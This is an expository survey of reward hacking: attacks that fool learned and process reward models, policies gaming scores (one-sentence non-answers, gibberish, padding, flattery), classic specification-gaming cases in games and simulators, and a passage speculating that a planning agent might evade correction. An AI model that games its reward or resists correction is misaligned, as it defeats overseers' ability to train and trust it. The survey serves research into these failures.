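Training a policy to score highly exposes some of a reward model's errors, but a deliberate search can find more. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to search for such errors. The policy earns reward for answers that the target reward model scores above a typical answer but a second reward model scores very low. Strong disagreement between the two models suggests that an answer is unusual and probably bad.

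Researchers attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the policy's answer above another answer that the judges preferred. With four human annotators as judges, the success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. This succeeded against the same reward models only 18% to 24% of the time, often because the answers were still decent despite oddities such as too much formatting.

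Each of the three reward models had a different weakness. One overrated answers that repeated the question, another didn't penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others. People rejected these answers, so by the test in the previous section the exploits look like fitting errors.

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added around 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as before.

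Adv-RM mainly improved stability, and the best quality the policies reached rose only slightly. Adding many more than 1,000 bad answers made results worse, perhaps because the answers were too alike. The procedure also took three times as much computing as normal training. Because Adv-RM searches for answers on which the two reward models disagree, it misses bad answers that both overrate.

The attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* needs no second reward model and does not require answers to be readable. It trains a language model whose output passes through a fixed scrambling step, so the target reward model receives strings of unrelated fragments. The language model's only feedback is the target's score. The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models choose between answers.

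The reward model gave answers by GPT-5, a strong language model, an average score of 17.5 on 100 test questions. Two versions of the attack, which uses the reward model's scores to search for high-scoring gibberish, averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the second version, all 800 pieces of gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. Random strings averaged −3.4, and none outscored GPT-5's answers. Being unlike the training data is therefore not enough to earn a high score, and only the guided search found gibberish that the reward model overrated.

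The first version's answers also scored high only at full length. When the experimenters cut them short, the shortened answers scored below GPT-5's at every length tested up to 1,792 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The average then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. A developer who checked only shorter passages would have seen nothing alarming.

This result shows that severe errors exist, but not that normal training would reach them. The attack ran without a KL penalty, and its scrambling step produced text that an ordinary policy would almost never write. Adv-RM is closer to normal use because its policy writes its answers directly. Only runs that train a policy to maximize the score, with no intention to attack the reward model, can show what normal training does.

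### Reward models that grade reasoning

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) includes such runs. The paper studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, not just the final answer. It applies three increasingly strong kinds of pressure to models from two families, Skywork and Qwen.

The mildest was to edit existing solutions. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution without changing the mathematics moved most scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption should have lowered the score sharply. Scores from the Qwen model fell by 0.78 on average, but those from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model fell by only 0.15.

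Tiwari and colleagues then used the reward models' gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the score, to search for short strings that would make flawed solutions score higher. On the smallest Skywork model, a 100-token string raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same string raised the average for eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's scores barely changed, and the Qwen model's score for the flawed solutions fell.

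The third kind of pressure was plain reinforcement learning. A small language model was trained on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as its only reward. Against the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Against the Qwen model, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered each one with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

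The Qwen reward model, which had resisted the gradient search, failed most completely in training. It scored a whole solution by its worst step. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, so the flawed step still kept the score low. A policy in training could avoid that low score by leaving out the mathematics altogether.

This second failure probably comes from the choice of target, which would make it a specification gap rather than a fitting error, even though a neural network computed the reward. The Qwen model's task was to find the first wrong step, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step. A model that performed this task perfectly could therefore still give the empty answer full marks.

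The Skywork result is more of a mixture, and Tiwari and colleagues tried to measure its parts. They had the trained policy's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

The 43% of the gain lost to rewording depended on particular wording. In the first experiment, rewording ordinary solutions, which training had not selected, lowered their scores by only about 0.02 points on average. That experiment used the larger Skywork model, but damage from the rewording itself still probably explains little of the loss. The other 57% of the gain survived, but it can't reflect much real progress because almost all the answers were still wrong. The policy had apparently also learned to produce kinds of mathematical content that the reward model scored highly.

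### Can fresh feedback keep up?

Developers can respond to these results by continually retraining the reward model on judgments of the policy's latest outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots, so that the model stays accurate on what the policy currently produces.

Gao and colleagues estimated from their curves that if a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward should be b × d × log k higher than with a single reward model. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, where a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single reward model left no gain at d = 7.4, but four stages would leave a gain of about 5.1. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

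Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds of feedback, again with a gold model in place of people. After one round, the true score fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the score stayed above its starting level even at high divergence. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original state each time.

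Fresh feedback substantially reduced overoptimisation in this small-scale test, but the improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The timing of the correction also mattered, because policies that continued training from an overoptimised version of themselves often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

Even when human judgments are perfect, they may be too expensive to collect for everything the policy does, and an agent that can plan might exploit the gaps. If it can predict the results of actions it has never taken, it might work out which unfamiliar situations the reward model overrates, perhaps by examining the reward model itself, and plan a route to one of them. People can correct a reward model only after they see what it got wrong. Here no earlier attempt would have warned them, and the first might already do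 irreversible harm. An agent that expected the correction might even try to prevent it, because losing the overrated outcome would count as a loss under the current reward model.

The argument assumes that the agent aims at the reward model's score, rather than having picked up habits that happened to score well in training. It also assumes that the situations with the highest scores are bad. A sufficiently robust reward model might make mistakes and still give its highest scores to outcomes that people would welcome.

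None of the experiments above tests this scenario, because every policy in them learned from many scored attempts, which produce strange answers that people can notice and correct. Gao and colleagues excluded deliberate manipulation of the reward model because they considered their systems too weak for it, and warned that their curves might no longer hold for stronger systems capable of it.

Developers could respond by penalising any outcome that looks unfamiliar, before anyone knows whether it is good. The agent would then have to fool the detector of unfamiliar outcomes, although recognising that something is strange should be easier than judging its value. The penalty would also discourage outcomes that are new and good.

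## How closely does exploiting a reward model resemble an adversarial attack?

In ordinary training, the algorithm searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those answers turn out to be bad. Several researchers have treated this process as a kind of attack, even though nobody sets out to fool the reward model.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives a short version of the argument. If a neural network computes how good an outcome is, and another system has the task of maximizing that network's output, the second system has an incentive to find and exploit the network's errors, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. Learned rewards must therefore become adversarially robust, meaning they should give correct outputs even when a system searches for inputs that break them. The paper also describes the real boat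 race as a case of gaming a proxy, but it draws the comparison with adversarial examples for a proxy that a neural network computes.

Many plans for making an advanced AI system safe rely on a helper model, such as a reward model, to train or check it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives each plan a subjective risk rating based on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to. It rates training on a reward model as high risk, because the training aims for a higher score. It rates training a system to imitate human demonstrations as low to medium risk, because the system mostly gains by matching the demonstrations.

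The essay's main experimental evidence comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to play against KataGo, which is stronger than any human player. Their program won 97% of its games, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit because they are trained to withstand an opponent. The attacker did not have to be sophisticated either, and according to the essay, the "adversary" of a reward model may be just a simple training algorithm.

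### Comparing the two

The table compares a typical attack on an image classifier with ordinary training on a reward model.

| Property | Attack on an image classifier | Training on a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A network fitted to labelled pictures | A network fitted to human comparisons |
| Inputs | Altered pictures that were not in its data | New answers that were not in its data |
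| Goal of the search | A wrong label | A high score, deserved or not |
| Size of the change | Usually tiny | No limit on a single answer |
| Access to the target | Often gradients, sometimes only outputs | Usually only scores |
| Transfer to other models | Common | Weak or absent in the tests by Bukharin and colleagues |
| Retraining on failures | Helps, but other attacks may still work | Helps, but other exploits may remain |
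| Appearance to people | Normal | Often odd, but sometimes convincing |

The size of the change matters less than it may seem. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual limit on size a simplification that helps research. An attacker whose malicious program evades a detector has succeeded whether or not the program resembles a harmless one, and a person trying to get a copyrighted picture past a filter can rotate it.

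Small changes can fool reward models too, although the results depend on the method. Bukharin and colleagues tried two older attacks on language models, one that swaps words for synonyms and one that changes the style of a text, with 50 attempts per prompt. Swapping words led the reward model to prefer the worse of two answers on 19% of new prompts, while changing the style never did. Neither attack passed a stricter test, which required an answer that the reward model scored above average and the gold model scored near the bottom. But that test was poorly suited to small changes, because an edit that preserves the meaning of a decent answer should rarely make it terrible.

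*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) ran a stronger search. It used the reward model's gradients to find the words that most influenced the score, had GPT-4o reword the answer at those points, and repeated this until the reward model's preference changed. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model scored an answer that suggested breathing exercises above one that said it was good the user enjoyed drinking. After GPT-4o reworded both answers, the reward model scored the second higher. This comes close to an adversarial example in the narrow sense. But a policy in ordinary training has no access to those gradients, and nothing requires it to keep an answer's meaning fixed.

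Training can be harmful even without access to the reward model's gradients. Hendrycks and colleagues note that real attackers can often only submit inputs and read the outputs, and the attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* also needed only scores.

The difference in transfer could be more revealing. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, explains that a picture made to fool one network often fools others, which may give it the same wrong label. If adversarial examples came only from accidental quirks of each network, separately trained networks would be unlikely to share them. The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues transferred poorly, which might suggest that reward models fail through individual quirks. But their method misses weaknesses that its two reward models share. Researchers have found a preference for long answers in many reward models, and attacks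 that exploit it could transfer easily.

A reward model that resists one attack after retraining could still have errors that the attack no longer finds. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes this problem in image classifiers that developers had trained on slightly altered pictures. The usual search no longer found errors in them, but adversarial examples made for other networks still worked. Leike and colleagues proposed having people review newly found failures and add them to the training data, but warned that this might require more data than developers could afford.

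When adversarial training works well, the attacks that still succeed begin to make sense to people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network that had learned to resist small changes to handwritten digits. To change its answer, an attacker had to do things like erase part of the loop of a 9 so that it looked like a 4 or a 7. For a reward model, the equivalent would be that the easiest way to raise an answer's score is to improve the answer.

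### Is the likeness more than the fact that models make errors?

John_Maxwell argued in the forum post *The Goodhart Game* (2019) that the analogy between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law is only an "intuition pump". On this view, the two cases share only the fact that the model does badly on some inputs. An attacker chooses an input because the model gets it wrong, whereas a system that maximises a learned score chooses an input because it scores highly, whether or not the model is wrong about it.

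Any model that makes errors is open to attack in principle. Suppose a classifier answers yes-or-no questions with 99% accuracy, and an attacker has another that is 99.9% accurate and makes its errors independently. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree. Only the weaker classifier is wrong on 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1%, of inputs, and only the stronger one is wrong on 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.1%. The weaker classifier is therefore wrong in about ten of every eleven disagreements. John_Maxwell concluded that eliminating adversarial examples would mean achieving perfect accuracy on every problem.

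The commenter Gurkenglas replied that this argument proves too much. A detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats is worse than a perfect detector, but a close-up of the sun is not an adversarial example, because it is far from any picture an attacker would be likely to start with. John_Maxwell answered that an adversarial example is any input that someone can deliberately find to make a classifier fail, and thought this was similar to Ian Goodfellow's definition. Gurkenglas was using the narrow definition of the term, and John_Maxwell the broad one. The broad definition makes it easier to classify reward-model exploits as adversarial examples, but makes the classification less informative.

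The objection about what each search is looking for does not depend on the definition. Suppose a policy could write any of three answers:

- an answer of quality 8 that the reward model scores correctly, at 8
- an answer of quality 5 that it scores at 9
- an answer of quality 0 that it scores at 7

An attacker looking for the largest error would choose the worthless answer, which the reward model overrates by 7 points, while a policy trained to maximize the score would produce the answer of quality 5, which is overrated by only 4. Searching for errors directly should therefore expose worse failures than ordinary training does, as Bukharin and colleagues found.

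Exploiting a reward model resembles an adversarial attack more closely as optimisation continues. Once a policy has found the best answers it can write, only errors in the reward model can raise its score further, so searching for a higher score becomes much the same as searching for errors. The gibberish attack depends on such errors from the start because everything it produces is worthless.

John_Maxwell proposed a different test that would measure the harm more directly. A program would receive examples of inputs and their values, then propose the input with the highest value. Its penalty would be the difference between the best possible value and the value of its choice. Most inputs would have negative values, and the program could decline to choose and receive zero. This would reward caution about unfamiliar inputs, and a model with some errors could still do well if they rarely led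 it to a bad choice.

### Does repeated human feedback make robustness only a matter of cost?

People can usually recognise a nonsensical answer, so new human feedback gives reward models some protection. If the reward model is retrained often enough, its errors on particular answers do no harm until the policy starts writing those answers.

On this view, robustness is a matter of sample efficiency, because a less robust reward model needs more human judgments to reach the same result. Larger models have tended to learn more from each example, so the problem might become easier as models grow.

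But the number of extra judgments could be very large. Suppose an exploit can use any combination of 20 stylistic tricks. A reward model that learns to ignore each trick separately might need about 20 corrections. If it learned to reject only the exact combinations that people had marked down, it could need more than a million, because there are 2²⁰ combinations. In that case, developers would do better to have people score the policy directly.

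Real reward models fall between these extremes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. It notes that reward models have given high scores to gibberish even when developers updated them during training, which is one reason developers also use a KL penalty. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, fresh feedback helped a good deal at first but little after the third round.

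The formula that Gao and colleagues derived for repeated feedback suggests one reason why some of the problem remains. New reward models reduce the loss that grows as the policy moves further from its starting point, but not the losses already included in the constant a. One such loss comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores, because that score is partly luck even when the human judgments are recent.

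Developers may also need more feedback as they train policies to be more capable. Much current training brings out abilities that a language model already has from its earlier training, which may take relatively few steps. Training a model to far outperform any human at a task could take many more, and collecting new judgments throughout would be expensive. It is unclear whether sample efficiency will improve fast enough to keep up.

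The finished product is the policy, so an error in the reward model is harmless unless it affects what the policy learns. If the policy earns rewards for bad behaviour before people notice, later corrections might either remove the behaviour or teach the policy to conceal it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests returning the policy to an earlier saved version and training it again with the corrected reward model. This would only require that the same exploit not work twice. The restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues follow a similar idea.

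### Two explanations of adversarial examples

If reward-model exploits and adversarial images had the same cause, they would have more in common than the way they are found. Researchers have not agreed on what causes adversarial examples, but there are two leading explanations.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the right label on ordinary pictures but that a small change can destroy or reverse. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of birds than of bicycles. Training rewards a network for using the texture even though people never notice it, and an attacker can add the texture to a picture of a bicycle.

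*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which, to simplify, researchers alter pictures of birds until a network classifies them as bicycles, then label them "bicycle". They do the reverse with pictures of bicycles. Every label looks wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these pictures performs well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help a network recognise real birds and bicycles.

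The essay also describes evidence that some adversarial examples are errors too rare to notice. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two nested high-dimensional spheres a point was on. It made no errors on 10 million random points, but the boundary it learned was wrong in most directions, so misclassified points had to exist. Random testing can therefore miss errors that a directed search might find.

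*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an explanation for adversarial examples based on how networks store information. A network represents each feature as a direction in its internal activity. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement, called superposition, usually works because few features are active at once, which keeps the interference small.

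An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 1, which could be enough to change the network's answer. The arithmetic resembles the earlier explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output.

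Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attack in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Superposition and vulnerability therefore seem to affect each other, at least in these networks.

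Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet18, a real image classifier. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates internal activity into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of robust classifiers more accurately, which suggests they had less superposition. In the classifier's last stage, a strong attack increased the number of active features from about 126 to 351, while a weaker attack barely changed it. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much superposition contributes in real networks, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in those networks and observe the effect.

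*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two explanations. It uses the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stand in for non-robust features. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. With fewer features to store, they had less superposition. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of the four settings.

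The design made this result likely. In the setting where features were active least often, a typical attack could change the input by a total of about 0.9, while no weak feature could be larger than 0.2, so an attack could erase any one weak feature or create a false one. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and says the explanation still needs testing in real models.

### Have researchers tested these explanations on reward models?

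*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies the idea of non-robust features directly. It trained sparse autoencoders on four reward models and looked for features that changed sharply when an edit reversed the model's preference. For one leading reward model, a simple classifier distinguished reworded pairs of answers from the originals with 95% accuracy using the autoencoder's features, compared with 51%, close to chance, using the raw internal activity.

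This shows that the edits leave a trace inside the reward model, but not that the features behind it caused the reversals. The classifier compared edited answers with unedited ones, so it could partly have recognised signs of GPT-4o's rewording. Suppressing the suspicious features is a better test of cause, and it restored the correct preference for only about 30% of the reworded pairs. A separate correction that learned to adjust each score restored about 20% of those pairs, but 81% of the pairs where the edit had only added a misleading phrase, such as a statement that a bad answer was safe.

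Researchers made all these edits, not a policy in training. Two other papers look for features connected with reward hacking itself. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between normal reasoning steps and steps that exploit the reward model, then removes their influence on the score. *HARVE* (2026) makes a similar correction without an autoencoder. Many reward models calculate a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in their final internal activity. *HARVE* compares a small set of good answers with answers that exploit cues such as length or polish, finds the directions in the activity associated with those cues, and removes the part of the weights that responds to them. In the boat-race example, this would mean setting the weight on an answer's length to zero.

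Length in that example partly resembles a non-robust feature, because it matched quality perfectly in the training data but stopped doing so once the policy began to pad its answers. But anyone can see that an answer is long, whereas people do not notice the patterns in the image experiments. A preference for length can also survive small edits and fail only when a policy exploits it heavily. The image theory may therefore explain reversals caused by rewording better than it explains padding.

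The evidence on superposition is weaker still. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the difficulty of finding the trace in the raw activity to superposition. But none of these three papers changes the amount of superposition in a reward model and then measures whether the model becomes harder for a policy to exploit, so the claim that superposition causes reward hacking still rests on an analogy with image classifiers.

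### When the reward model copies its raters

The likeness breaks down when the raters themselves reward the wrong thing. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers, one of which flatters the user, and choose the flattering one 70% of the time. Under the standard loss for reward models, the best difference between the two scores is the one that the sigmoid function turns into 0.7:

best difference = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

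A reward model that gives flattery an extra 0.85 points fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. One that ignored flattery would score both answers equally, raising the average loss from 0.61 to 0.69. Training therefore makes the reward model favour flattery, and more comparisons from the same raters would only make its estimate of 0.85 more precise. A policy that learned to flatter would be exploiting a specification gap.

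Adversarial training would not help, because raters would approve of the flattering answers again. A method like *HARVE* could remove the preference for flattery, but only by making the reward model's scores contradict the judgments it was trained on, so developers would first have to decide that the raters were wrong.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* cites earlier findings that reward models favour long and flattering answers, and notes that such answers may seem more helpful even to a careful reader. Gibberish, by contrast, fools only the reward model. In practice, flattery could exploit both the raters' errors and the reward model's own, as padding does when raters value length a little and the reward model overvalues it.

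People can also misjudge what they see, as they did when the simulated robot's claw only appeared to hold an object. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that their method could perform only as well as the human evaluator's sense of what looked correct.

The claw might still count as an adversarial example if the definition includes inputs that fool people. Research on images gives this some support. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist small changes, then searched for somewhat larger changes that would fool them. Those larger changes also affected what people reported seeing when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size did not, so the search had also found weaknesses in human vision.

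The grasping task exposed a different weakness from Gaziv's experiments, in which people misjudged a picture they could see in full. The task's single camera view didn't show how far the claw was from the object, so even a very careful evaluator could have been fooled.

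## What happens when agents exploit hand-coded rewards and simulator bugs?

Agents also exploit rewards that people wrote by hand, which involve no human raters or learned reward model. The earlier boat race example is based on the best-known case. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a game in which most people would say the aim is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other players. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course.

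OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers included the boat-racing game in an internal benchmark for racing games because they assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

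The game's code correctly awarded those points under its scoring rule, so the fault was in the rule itself. The rule causes little trouble for people, who know without being told that they are supposed to race. Dharna and colleagues add that the layout of the course mattered. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the same rule would probably not have taught the boat to circle, so a developer who read only the rule could easily have missed the problem.

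Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps towards a goal because the final reward alone is too hard to learn from. They note that shaping can change which behaviour earns the most unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives every situation a number, written Φ, and pays the agent only for changes in that number. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the formula is

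shaping reward = Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation).

Suppose Φ is the percentage of the course that lies behind the boat. Moving from 40 to 50 earns 10 points, and drifting back to 40 loses them. A full circle ends where it began, so it earns nothing overall. CoastRunners gave points for every hit and subtracted none when the boat returned to its starting point, so each lap of the lagoon raised the score.

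### Two exploits in StarCraft

Shaping caused a similar problem in a benchmark based on StarCraft II, a game in which players command armies. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a separate agent controls each unit on one side of a small battle, and the goal is to win as often as possible. By default, agents receive reward for damaging enemy units and for each kill, with a bonus for winning. Researchers can instead choose an unshaped reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

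The shaped reward counted damage to shields, and the units of one StarCraft race, the Protoss, have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave Protoss units alive when they could have killed them, repeatedly letting the shields recover and then depleting them again.

Suppose an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 health points, and the reward is 1 for each point of damage, 10 for a kill and 200 for a win. Destroying the enemy right away wins the battle and earns 360. Shooting down its shield ten times, letting it recover after each, earns 500 and leaves the enemy alive. The program adds up the damage correctly, so the error again lies in the reward rule. One fix would be to subtract a point for each shield point that recovers. This would make the damage reward potential-based, and each cycle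 of damage and recovery would then earn nothing.

The unshaped reward would also remove the incentive to farm shields, because it depends only on the result of the battle. But agents found an exploit without shaping too. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalled experiments in which the rewards rose and the team thought its agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the units had run outside the simulator's "field of control", where StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at the game, took over.

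A reward for winning would have been accurate here, since the agents' side did win more often. The software that connected the agents to the game was at fault because it let another program do the fighting and credited the agents with the result. The researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary.

Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, but Foerster places the episode in the "first experiments", so the order is uncertain. Either way, a better reward could stop agents from farming shields but would not stop them from leaving the battlefield.

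### Faults in the code

It is hard to tell whether the StarCraft programmers made a mistake at the boundary or never considered that units might cross it. Other exploits depend on code that clearly malfunctions.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that needs only the score from each game. Each round, their program tested 798 randomly altered copies of a network and combined the 50 best into a new one. In one of the games, Qbert, the player hops between cubes to change their colours. A trained network finished the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not advance to the second level.

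*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories about evolutionary algorithms, gives the previous best score as around 24,000. The fault was in the game's code, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know what caused it. The exploit was unreliable. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their opening conditions. It still averaged about 263,000, while networks from two other training runs with the same settings averaged about 17,000 and 5,000.

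A second Qbert exploit is harder to classify. The agent repeatedly jumps off the platform when an enemy is next to it, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points for an extra one. If so, the game may be working as designed, and the flaw is a rule that rewards an endless loop. Lehman and colleagues instead attribute the exploit to a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. The two accounts conflict, although Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers.

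A fault in a simulator can also make a sensible scoring rule fail. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project in which Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. The score favoured stops that put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot.

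Almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They created forces too large for the program to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero, just as adding 1 to 255 gives 0 in a counter that can hold only the values from 0 to 255. Low stress was the right thing to reward, but the simulator calculated it wrongly and reported no stress for a landing that would have been disastrous.

The same kind of fault can also lower a reward. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that in three Atari games, including Asterix, the software sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million. An agent that played Asterix almost perfectly could therefore end with any score between zero and a million, and a weaker agent could appear to be better. This is an implementation fault but not reward hacking, because the agent gains nothing from it.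 Training reinforces only behaviour that triggers bugs that raise the reward, just as it favours answers that a reward model overrates.

### Flawed rewards and under-constrained environments

Lehman and colleagues sorted many of their stories into "misspecified fitness functions", where the score was badly chosen, and "unintended debugging", where evolution exposed a bug. Dharna and colleagues wrote a sequel to that collection, with a similar division between flawed rewards and under-constrained environments. They attribute the CoastRunners case to a flawed reward and the StarCraft units' escape to an under-constrained environment, where the reward may be reasonable but a glitch or a missing restriction lets the agent avoid the challenge.

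Even when the reward is clearly at fault, the first fix may not work. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which the simulator worked properly but two scoring rules in a row were wrong. A researcher named Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off the ground and toppled over so that the foot swung up. Some scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

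In other cases, developers can change either the reward or the environment. In one example from Dharna and colleagues, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. The first version of the playground had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers.

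The researchers added boundary walls to the playground and a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues say that the case could have gone in either category, and they listed it under environments because the researchers had changed both the environment and the reward. They also say they would have counted the StarCraft units' escape as a flawed reward if the researchers had added a penalty instead of changing the boundary. The same exploit can therefore change category depending on how researchers fix it.

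Later versions of hide-and-seek had less ambiguous flaws. The simulator let agents push themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls of the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The rewards still correctly recorded who had found whom, so the error was in the simulated physics.

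These categories do not separate learned rewards from hand-coded ones. Dharna and colleagues place both CoastRunners and the robot's claw under flawed rewards, although the claw exploited human judgments through a reward model. Their scheme helps a developer decide what to repair, but it does not distinguish exploits that involved a fooled network from those that did not.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

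Individual stories cannot show what makes exploitation more likely. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a "true" reward for each task and nine flawed proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and measured how well the agents did on the true rewards. The proxies had three kinds of flaw:

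- Misweighting gives the right goals the wrong importance. For example, a traffic reward might count both travel time and acceleration, but penalise acceleration too little to limit emissions.
- An ontological error measures the right concept with the wrong quantity, such as using average speed to represent short journeys.
- A scope error measures too small an area or period. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

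All three are specification gaps, because the program computes the proxy exactly as written.

The highway task shows how average speed can mislead. Suppose nine cars are on a 1,000-metre stretch of highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten cars travel at 20 metres a second and each journey takes 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 25 metres a second and take 40 seconds each, so the average speed of the ten cars rises to 22.5 metres a second. But if the simulation lasts 500 seconds and the stopped car waits throughout, the average journey lengthens from 50 seconds to at least 86.

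In the experiment, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled and never merged, which raised the average speed but greatly increased the average journey time.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by factors of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so the change was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. In individual tasks, the true reward also fell when agents became more capable in other ways, such as by training for longer, controlling their actions more precisely or receiving better information.

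Proxies could cause trouble without being obviously bad. Most correlated positively with the true reward, often strongly, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents. The researchers also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested did poorly on at least one task.

In Riverraid, the true reward was the game's score, and one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks mostly flew better under this proxy and also scored more points, so the deliberate flaw did no harm. But some agents found an exploit that nobody had planned. They used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they survived without shooting or playing the game.

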